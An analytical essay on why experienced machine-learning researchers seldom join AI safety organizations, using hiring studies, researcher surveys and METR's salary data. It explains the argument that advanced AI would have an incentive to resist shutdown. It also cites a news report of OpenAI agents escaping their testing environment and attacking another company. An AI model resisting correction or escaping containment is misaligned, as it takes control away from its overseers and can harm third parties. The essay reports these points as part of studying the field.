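# Why experienced machine-learning practitioners rarely apply to AI safety organizations

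## Who counts as an experienced practitioner and how scarce they are among applicants

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Technical AI safety research is the scientific and engineering side of this work, and it aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and testable for dangerous behaviour. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a trained neural network, and evaluations researchers test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network.

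An AI safety organization is one whose main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Many are nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on ways to use untrusted models safely. Others include the British government's AI Security Institute, small companies, university groups, and policy or advocacy organizations that need few machine-learning people. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), also have safety teams and recruit from the same pool, but safety is not their main business, so they are counted separately.

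AI safety organizations regularly say that they need people with years of machine-learning experience and struggle to find them. This seems odd, because machine learning is a large profession and AI safety is about the technology that profession builds.

An experienced practitioner is a researcher or engineer with several years of professional machine-learning work after training, such as a professor, an industry research scientist or a senior engineer. Doctoral students do not count, even if their papers are excellent. This definition is imprecise, since a student who has run experiments for five years may be more useful to a safety team than an engineer who has spent six years on data pipelines. Employers mostly want someone who can work without supervision and supervise others, and they use years on the job as a proxy for that.

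The relevant jobs are research scientist, research engineer, and the research leads and managers above them. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives some idea of how common they are. It covers safety and security postings from the three years to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Research skills appeared in 43% of postings, software engineering in 20.7%, and both in 9.9%. Research and management, the closest match to a research lead, appeared together in 4%. The figures include frontier labs and policy research, and the tags don't record years of experience, so the figures show the type of work better than the seniority.

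### Six steps to a hire

For an experienced practitioner to end up in a safety organization, six things have to happen.

1. The person knows the field exists and roughly what it does.
2. They think the risk matters. Somebody who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched stops here.
3. They see work that fits, meaning a research problem that uses their skills and looks to them like good science.
4. They accept the terms: pay, place, standing among colleagues, and the employer's runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it already has.
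5. They apply.
6. They are hired.

The proposed explanations for the shortage differ on the step at which practitioners drop out, so they call for different remedies. For example, a higher salary would not help recruit someone who dropped out at step two.

Losses at successive steps also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half the people who reach each of the first five steps get past it. Then one in 32 applies, about 3%, although no single obstacle stopped more than half of those who met it. Removing any one obstacle would only double the number of applications. So looking for a single reason may be a mistake, and a reform that works can still look disappointing. Real careers are less orderly than this, and a call from a former colleague can put an offer in front of somebody who has never thought about the risk.

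### What employers say they lack

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what employers want. The team worked at MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering the field with established safety researchers for research projects of about ten weeks. In the winter and spring of 2024, they held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists and policy experts. They then sorted researchers into types.

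Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and set new directions. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who runs many experiments quickly and learns from each. Amplifiers know enough of the technical work to take part in it, but their strength is managing people and projects and explaining results. The interviewees' priorities differed by employer:

| Employer | Wanted first | Wanted next |
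|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

University groups also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the others did.

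The importance of experience varies across this table. Frontier labs wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background, because they had a backlog of experiments and needed people who could design and run them unaided. Small organizations wanted Iterators with some experience, but not necessarily a lot. Most small organizations form around one founder's idea and have little use for a second person with a vision. On this evidence, they have the least room for the most senior candidates, professors with their own research programmes, although most employers said they would make an exception for somebody with a strong record of ideas. The practitioner who fits best has spent years running experiments or managing people who do. Even then, yams and colleagues thought an Iterator hired from outside the field might need six months or more of retraining.

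The team began the project to test the claim that the field's greatest shortage is of research leaders. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate", and true mainly of mid-sized organizations, where people skills often mattered more than scientific vision.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking in the comments on the version that yams and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote that managers were the team's most important opening and hard to fill, since the job called for experience in a research or engineering setting, a liking for managing people, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. Yams replied that the two views were compatible, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a count of the people needed will always show more Iterators, even where a missing manager is holding up hiring. I think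 the reply is right, at least about the counting, and it explains how a shortage of a few dozen senior people could slow a whole field.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, found a similar picture when its staff spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers struggled most to find people who care about AI risk and can take charge of a piece of work without help. Their ideal engineer has shipped good code somewhere demanding and can help a junior colleague who is stuck. Their ideal research lead is a recognized expert with publications and a professional network. The managers did not require years of safety experience, since hardly anybody has it, and did not strictly require years of any experience, since a few impressive projects could do instead. BlueDot also noted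 that these employers have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match big technology companies on pay. It named missing context about AI risk as the biggest barrier for capable outsiders, though this finding deserves some caution because the same page advertises BlueDot's course as the solution.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) gives a different list from other employers, based on the profiles that 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI found hardest to hire. The summary lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field, but not senior machine-learning researchers. People also don't need ten years of experience to contribute, according to the summary. However, the respondents' needs extended well beyond technical research, and the summary doesn't include how many named each profile. The results therefore weaken the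 claim that experienced practitioners are the *main* shortage, but not the claim that they are scarce.

The evidence for a shortage is also less independent than it looks, because much of the apparent agreement comes from one organization's interviews. MATS found the same lack of senior supervisors when it interviewed employers again in late 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents, reached the same conclusion about technical research, but it relies heavily on MATS's publications, as its writer acknowledges.

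### How rare is "rarely"?

No AI safety organization is known to publish a breakdown of its job applicants by seniority, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical opening for a research lead draws two experienced candidates or forty.

The closest data on how many applicants are experienced comes from admissions to MATS, which is a fellowship and not an employer. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned and apparently internal analysis, reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 received offers. The breakdown is by research track. A companion analysis, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, tracks applicants' education level and whether they are still enrolled somewhere, which is a weak guide to seniority because a doctorate may be one year old or twenty. MATS lists senior researchers and technical leads from industry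 among its fellows but does not say how many.

Publishing such data is feasible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit outside AI safety, gathered the backgrounds of 85 applicants for a single engineering job from their CVs and LinkedIn profiles, and reported what predicted success. On a much larger scale, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, found that workers with ten or more years of experience submitted 66% of the applications for senior-level jobs and 30% of those for entry-level jobs. If experienced people are a small minority of applicants for senior safety jobs, that would be unusual, but nobody has published their share.

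"Rarely" can mean few applications in absolute terms or a small share of a large pool. If an opening draws 20 experienced applicants and 20 juniors, and three years later the same 20 experienced people apply alongside 380 juniors, the experienced share drops from half to 5% even though just as many experienced people applied. Something like this growth in junior applicants has certainly happened. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, even though the programme grew. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026. A hiring manager reading through that many applications will feel that senior people never apply, whether their number has fallen, held steady or doubled.

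Some people take safety jobs without ever entering an applicant pool. Organizations fill many positions in closed rounds, and *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* says senior and leadership roles are probably especially under-represented on the public board for this reason. A professor who joins a nonprofit after a dinner conversation has passed all six steps but would never show up in a count of applications. An engineer who joins the safety team at a frontier lab has passed the first three steps, just as someone at a nonprofit has. That engineer leaves the nonprofit's vacancy unfilled but plainly didn't doubt the risk, which matters a lot for explaining the shortage.

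Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that mentorship was still the field's main bottleneck. But he also said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for the summer programme, that MATS had to turn down about 80% of them, and that at least a hundred of those rejected were good enough. So more people are willing and able to supervise newcomers than MATS takes on. Mentoring a fellow for a few months doesn't require leaving one's job, which may be why there are volunteers for it but too few for full-time posts. If so, the losses occur at step four or later. Kidd did not say how many of the 275 came from outside the field, and if most already work in safety, little can be inferred from the figure about experienced practitioners elsewhere.

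### The size of the field and of the pool

No reliable headcount of the field exists for 2026. The estimated staff of about 70 technical groups added up to roughly 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. The technical total grew by about 21% a year, and at that rate, it would be around 750 now.

That estimate includes some people at safety organizations who don't do safety research, but it probably misses more people than it wrongly includes. It leaves out Chinese groups and academics who work on safety problems without using the label, and it understates the staff of some groups it lists. It also counts only 85 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in a newspaper-style opinion column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people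 making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A range of 600 to 1,500 technical workers seems reasonable, and the upper end depends mostly on how many academics are counted.

The number of experienced machine-learning people is even harder to estimate, because the profession has no register and its job titles mean different things at different companies. Conference papers give only a rough indication. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, most with several authors. But many of those authors are students, many appear on more than one paper, and most engineers in industry never submit anything. A fair guess is that there are tens of thousands of experienced researchers worldwide, and the total could reach the hundreds of thousands if it includes every senior engineer who builds or runs machine-learning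 systems. Only part of this larger group could do the research that safety organizations need.

If the pool held 30,000 people, the low end of the range, and one in a hundred applied to a safety organization in a given year, there would be 300 experienced applicants. That is equal to about half the technical workforce counted in 2025, or about four applicants for each of 70 organizations. Even this small share of the profession could be enough to supervise a good part of the juniors now leaving the fellowships, provided employers were willing to hire the experienced applicants.

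## What 97 conference authors said about AI risk, and what later surveys found

The simplest explanation for the shortage is that machine-learning practitioners doubt the risk from AI, and so drop out at the second of the six steps. If most of the profession doubted it, employers could improve pay, prestige and hiring methods and still get few applications.

This explanation assumes that most experienced practitioners doubt the risk and that their doubt keeps them from applying. There is a fair amount of evidence, going back to 2016, on whether they doubt it. There is much less on whether doubt keeps them from applying, because hardly anyone besides Vael Gates, in 2022, has asked the same researchers both what they believe and what they would be willing to work on.

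### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates, whose later organization, Arkose, does outreach to mid-career researchers, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Ninety-two had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were experts recommended informally. Many conference authors are students, so the sample included experienced practitioners but was not limited to them. Gates presented arguments and discussed people's reactions rather than sending a questionnaire, and a small team later tagged the transcripts and counted the recurring answers.

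The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Designers can't write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a measurable target that approximates their intent. For example, a video site might train its recommender to maximize hours watched, as a stand-in for viewers' enjoyment. The gap between target and intent does little harm while the system is weak, but a much more capable system can raise its score in ways nobody would have approved.

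The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. A system that plans ahead can work out that it won't reach its goal if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. This is called an instrumental incentive, because staying on is only a means to something else. Together, the two arguments describe a system that has a slightly wrong goal and a reason to resist correction, which is worse than either problem alone.

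The interviewees disagreed about whether each argument was valid. Some who rejected the first argument thought designers would choose the objective well enough to avoid the problem. Others expected engineers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI, thought testing would catch faults before release, or thought an imperfectly aligned system could still be safe enough. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, which in their view limited how bad the AI version could be. The usual replies to the second argument were that nobody would design a training objective that produced such incentives, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned systems.

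These objections affect recruitment differently. A researcher who thinks the arguments are confused won't be interested in alignment. One who expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem may agree that the work needs doing but not see why it needs a separate field or employer. The second researcher has a point, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions. The real disagreement is over whether methods that work when people can check a system's output will keep working when they no longer can.

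Gates also asked when, if ever, AI would match people across the board, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 75% said at some point in the conversation that it would come eventually, while 22% thought it never would, most often because they couldn't see how AI at the time would lead to it. Of those who expected it, 32% thought it would take up to 50 years and 40% thought 50 to 200 years (some people gave more than one answer). Believing that AGI would come was close to a precondition for worrying about it, and people who expected it sooner tended to be more interested in alignment research. This makes sense, since someone who accepts both arguments but doesn't expect the dangerous system until 2150 can reasonably leave the problem to later researchers.

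In early 2022, many machine-learning researchers didn't yet know enough about AI safety to have doubts about it. Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. More senior people were somewhat more likely to know both terms. These shares are probably much higher now, because the interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Who would do the work

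Gates also asked some of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested and another three were already doing such work. The 24% is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible, so as not to frustrate them. If none of the other 42 would have been interested, the share falls to 13%. The true figure for all 97 is presumably between the two.

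Even 13% of 30,000 experienced researchers, a low estimate of the pool, would be 3,900 people, more than six times the roughly 600 who did technical safety work in 2025. But saying yes in a friendly conversation takes much less commitment than applying for a job, and nearly all of the 13 who said yes attached conditions. They said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to take it up.

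The people who said no mostly gave reasons other than disbelief, though disbelief would have come up more often if Gates had asked every sceptic the question. Some felt the problem wasn't theirs to solve because they had other priorities, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of the field to be useful. Interviewees commonly assumed that somebody else, such as the leading AI companies or the government, was handling the problem or soon would be.

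Interviewees most often asked for a concrete technical problem that fitted the skills they already had. Gates came to think that they had heard the question as something like "do I have enough freedom in my research to take on a related project?", which is a much smaller question than whether to change employers. A general case for AI risk doesn't tell a specialist in, say, optimization theory which part of her ten years of expertise she could use. She would drop out at the third step, even if she found the case convincing.

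Gates had expected agreement with the arguments and willingness to do the work to go together, but found that they mostly didn't. A follow-up five to six months after the interviews supports this. Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported that it led them to do something new at work. None of the 13 who had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment were among those 12.

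The follow-up figures need some caution because people were reporting on themselves to someone who had talked with them for an hour, there was no comparison group, and it is unclear how much a "new action" involved. With numbers this small, the lack of overlap between the 12 and the 13 could be partly luck. Still, the conversations changed beliefs more than three times as often as they changed anything at work, and nobody is known to have changed jobs, so it is hard to conclude that agreement is the main thing missing.

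Gates found slight evidence that stronger researchers were more likely to accept the arguments, contrary to the version of the doubt explanation in which the best researchers see through them. Interviewees who rejected both arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some would look meaningful by chance.

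Age made no clear difference in the interviews, and academics were slightly more interested in alignment work than people in industry. A larger survey from the same year, however, found that early-career researchers were more concerned about AI risk than older ones, and industry researchers more than academics. Experienced people may therefore be a little more doubtful than juniors, but the difference does not appear big enough in either set of answers to explain why thousands of juniors apply and few experienced people do.

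### Rising support for safety research

Ninety-seven interviews from one winter can't show a trend. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has polled people who publish at leading AI venues. One of its questions is whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how machine-learning researchers answered a very similar question from a separate team in 2019.

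| Year of survey | Researchers | Want safety prioritized more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% |
| 2019 (separate team) | 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 70% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

The 2023 figure comes from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 72% appears in an account of that round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

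Most of the increase had apparently happened by 2019, well before chatbots brought AI risk into the newspapers. The wording of the 2019 question may have contributed, because that team described safety in broad terms that few engineers would object to, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". But AI Impacts got about the same result from its own question in 2022, so the increase since 2016 is real even if its date is uncertain.

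The later figures look flat, but they probably understate the change. Each question was about how much priority safety research should get compared with what it had at the time, and the technical side of the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Someone who wanted more safety research in 2022 and got it could have answered "about the same" in 2024, yet most respondents evidently still wanted more. The share who wanted "much more" had also more than doubled since 2016, to about a third in both 2022 and 2023.

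These answers don't measure belief in catastrophe, since a researcher might support more safety research just to make medical image classifiers fail less often. AI Impacts has also asked about one of the more dramatic arguments for AI risk, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development and speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents in 2016 thought this argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, meaning they put the chance above 60%. In the 2023 round, 9% called it quite likely and 20% called it likely, also 29% in total, according to the results page, *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*. Support for safety research therefore grew by half while the share who thought this argument likely to be correct stayed the same.

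In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also showed respondents an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose case for worrying about advanced AI combines the two ideas that Gates later used. About 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But about 63% thought that working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it more valuable. Opinion has changed a lot since then, but these answers still show that an employer can learn little about who might join a field from how many people approve of it.

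### How much risk researchers see

AI Impacts also asks respondents for probabilities. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median answer to the general form of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The question covered extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is close to what safety organizations mean by catastrophic risk.

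Expected dates have also moved earlier. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098, which is 56 years later even though the two milestones sound much alike. Forecasts this sensitive to wording shouldn't carry much weight. Still, fewer colleagues now agree with the people in Gates's interviews who had put AGI a century away.

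The main criticism of these surveys is about who answers them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have over-represented researchers who were alarmed about AI. A reader who commented under Grace's summary noted that only 15% of the people invited had answered, and that researchers who see little risk may not open an invitation to a survey about it. The response rate fell to about 10% in the latest round, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

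AI Impacts has two replies. Its team compared response rates in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had answered at similar rates. However, it can only compare traits it knows for people who didn't reply, and it doesn't know their opinions. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts also says that the team asked about extinction and similar outcomes in several ways and got similar answers each time. This addresses the complaint that a single odd question produced the result, but not the complaint about unopened emails. The survey is probably biased in the other direction too, since frontier labs now publish less at these venues and their staff are likely to be under-represented.

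For recruitment, counting people instead of percentages avoids most of these survey problems. In the latest round, 1,489 researchers answered some form of the extinction question. Of these, 51% (about 760 people) put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% (about 390) put it at 25% or more. The larger group outnumbers the technical safety workforce of 2025, and it includes only people who answered one email. Some of them are students and some already work on safety. But even if the other 17,800 people invited all thought the subject was nonsense, several hundred published researchers would still take the risk seriously.

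Researchers appeared much less alarmed in a University College London survey. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still name deepfakes when asked what worries her most. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

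The London question may be the better guide to career choices, because people are more likely to change jobs over their main worry than over a probability they estimated only to fill in a form. The answers also suggest that many researchers who care about harm from AI would not recognize their own concern in a job advert about loss of control. Yet 3% of a pool of 30,000 would be 900 people.

### Doubt without much acquaintance

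Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, asked about knowledge as well as opinion. It found that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both statements. An engineer can consistently think that her colleagues should take the possibility seriously and that the people who talk about it most exaggerate. She would count as concerned in nearly any survey, but may well find safety researchers tiresome to be around.

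Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This is a more general form of the second argument that Gates used, and most of the case that people could lose control of AI depends on it. Only 21% of the experts had heard of the term. Unless they had met the idea under another name, most of them can't have formed their view of the risk by examining this argument and finding a flaw in it.

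The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Gates saw a similar but weak pattern. This could be because people who find a subject silly don't read about it, so the pattern doesn't show that explaining the arguments would produce concern. About 10% of the people Field invited took part, and few of them came from industry. The survey therefore provides little evidence about senior engineers at companies, whom many safety organizations would most like to hire.

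### From approving to applying

People can agree that society should do more of something without wanting to do it themselves. Most doctors would probably support more research into antibiotic resistance, but very few will leave their practice to do it. To get from "somebody should work on this" to "I should work on this", a person has to think that the work can succeed and that she would be good at it, and she has to prefer it to what she does now. None of the surveys covers all of this, but the 2016 answers about Russell's argument suggest that many people stop when they compare the work with what they currently do.

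So outright disbelief can't be the main explanation. It removes perhaps half of the profession, if the splits in Gates's interviews are any guide, but the other half would still be enormous compared with the number of jobs. In terms of the six steps, disbelief is one of several factors that each cut the pool by about half.

A weaker form of the explanation holds up better. BlueDot's hiring managers said they struggled to find people who *care* about AI risk, and someone who answers 10% in a survey but carries on with the same work is not the kind of person they meant. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities answered a similar question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their median answer was 25%. But the gap between 10% and 25% can't explain much by itself, because even a 10% chance of human extinction would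 justify almost any change of career for someone who really believed it and thought they could help.

More likely, most respondents don't treat their answer as something to act on. They produced it in a few seconds, about an event with no precedent, and nobody they work with behaves as if it were true. Respondents with such shallow concern would pass the second step in a survey but fail it in a job interview. Shallow concern would also make every later obstacle more effective, because people with a vague conviction won't accept the large pay cut that people with a firm one might. If that is right, doubt and pay aren't competing explanations, because the pay needed to attract someone depends on how strongly they believe in the work.

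If weak belief in the risk were the main obstacle, applications from experienced people should have risen soon after the median estimate of extinction risk doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because employers don't publish applications by seniority.

### Views since the incidents of 2026

Nearly all of these answers are old by the field's standards. Gates's interviews predate ChatGPT, and the AI Impacts data were more than 18 months old when they were published. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts a later incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment together and attacked another AI company.

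This bears on two replies Gates heard in 2022. Some interviewees had said that testing would catch problems before release, but here the harm happened during testing. Others had said they would need to see examples of the risk in current systems before they took an interest, and they now have one. A sceptic can still answer that people found the agents and stopped them, roughly as believers in oversight had predicted.

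The few surveys from 2026 are much weaker than the older ones. Between 1 and 9 October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to a Romanian report on the poll, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and most thought the major risks came from how people would use it.

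In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% of respondents thought that AGI could never be built, compared with 22% of Gates's interviewees four and a half years earlier. Cybernews asked about matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, an easier standard than replacing every job, which Gates asked about. Even so, this belief, which came closest to ruling out concern in 2022, seems to have become rare.

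There is weaker evidence of a change in views on policy. Almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% had preferred a slower pace over the next five years and another 34% a faster one. With 103 people, the margin of error on a figure near 40% is more than nine percentage points either way, so opinion could easily have been the same in both surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll with two answers added together, so counting it as a second finding would be unwise.

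More than 270 experts who were already close to the subject took part in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to NDTV, they estimated a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI will cause over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. However, they were a mixed group of AI experts, and a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers and describes people at the leading companies as worried above all about automating AI research, their own job. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that some formerly sceptical observers have partly changed their minds, but that many premises of the argument remain hotly contested.

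Greater alarm won't necessarily produce more applicants. The researchers who made specific requests to Gates wanted a problem close to their own research and some incentive to work on it, and a frightening incident provides neither. An alarmed researcher who wants the frontier companies to slow down can instead sign a public letter, as employees of those companies did in 2026, and keep her current job.

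## METR and the pay gap with industry

Low pay could also explain the shortage. If safety organizations pay much less than other employers, people who accept the risk and like the work will still drop out at step four, when they look at the terms. METR is a useful test of this explanation because it offers salaries as high as a frontier lab's and still can't hire as many people as it wants.

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors as obsessed with the chart, although METR had only about 30 staff at the time. Because the chart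 has made METR well known outside the field, obscurity is a poor explanation for its vacancies.

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was limited by a shortage of people rather than money. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), she wanted to grow METR's team of 35 to many times its size and said METR could already raise the money to do so. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study. METR was offering up to about $503,000 a year at the time.

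Barnes's claim that money isn't the problem is fairly credible, because the head of a charity has little reason to tell donors that unless she believes it. Business Standard reports that METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay about 140 people $503,000 each for a year. METR is also growing, from about 30 staff to about 35 within 2026, but much more slowly than Barnes would like.

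Barnes is not reported to have said how many people apply or how many of them are experienced. METR could have too few applicants, too few it considers good enough, or too few who accept its offers. Poor pay could reduce applications or acceptances, but it wouldn't directly explain why METR turns people down.

### Base salaries

In March 2026, METR advertised for technical staff at $285,548 to $503,116 a year. The range is wide partly because the advert, *Member of Technical Staff*, combined openings for research engineers, research scientists and research leads. Two months later, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher on its Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks from the company's own models. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* lists duties including defending models against poisoned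 training data and tracking how far AI was automating OpenAI's research.

OpenAI's entire range fits inside METR's. The midpoint of METR's range is about $394,000, which is $24,000 more than the midpoint of OpenAI's.

Other adverts show a similar overlap:

| Job | Posted base salary |
|---|---|
| METR, research staff (undated advert) | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR, technical staff (March 2026) | $285,548 to $503,116 |
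| METR, cyberforensics (September 2026) | $402,048 to $578,583 |
| OpenAI, safety researcher (May 2026) | $295,000 to $445,000 |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | $555,000 |

The cyberforensics range comes from *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that is scathing about METR's independence from OpenAI. The top of that range is higher than the base salary OpenAI advertised for the head of its Preparedness effort. METR also said in its undated advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, that it was open to paying very experienced and exceptional researchers "much higher" than the range.

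METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its job adverts support this. The page also lists benefits such as 21 weeks of parental leave and retirement contributions matched up to 8% of salary. It does not list equity (company shares or share-like units). METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to give.

### Total pay over four years

Most of the pay at a frontier lab is equity. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That comes to about $6 billion. The Journal compared the total with OpenAI's 2025 revenue and found it could reach 46%, so the $1.5 million figure is annual.

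Suppose a senior researcher can choose between METR, a frontier lab and a smaller safety nonprofit, and would stay for four years. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- METR and the lab each pay the top of their posted range, taking METR's March advert for technical staff and OpenAI's for a safety researcher.
- The smaller nonprofit pays $200,000. This is a guess for the sake of illustration and does not come from an advert.
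- The lab's equity is worth OpenAI's 2025 average each year, and its share price stays flat.
- She gets no raises or bonuses. All amounts are before tax and leave out benefits.

| | METR | Frontier lab | Smaller nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary per year | $503,000 | $445,000 | $200,000 |
| Salary over four years | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Equity over four years | None | $6.0 million | None |
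| Total | $2.0 million | $7.8 million | $0.8 million |

On these assumptions, the lab pays nearly four times as much as METR, even though METR's salary is higher. METR's retirement match would add at most $160,000 over the four years, which hardly changes the result.

The equity figure is the most doubtful number in the table. It is a mean, so a few very large awards could raise it far above what a typical employee gets. It also covers everyone from star researchers to office staff, and a senior researcher probably gets more than most of them. If she received only a fifth of the average, or $300,000 a year, her four-year total at the lab would be about $3 million, still 50% more than at METR. METR pays more only if her equity is worth less than about $58,000 a year, or 4% of OpenAI's average.

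Equity is also riskier than salary. If the shares became worthless, she would have been about $230,000 better off at METR. A cautious person should value a share in a private company at less than its official price, because she may be unable to sell it for years. But even if she counts her equity at half its official value, the lab offers $4.8 million, more than twice METR's total.

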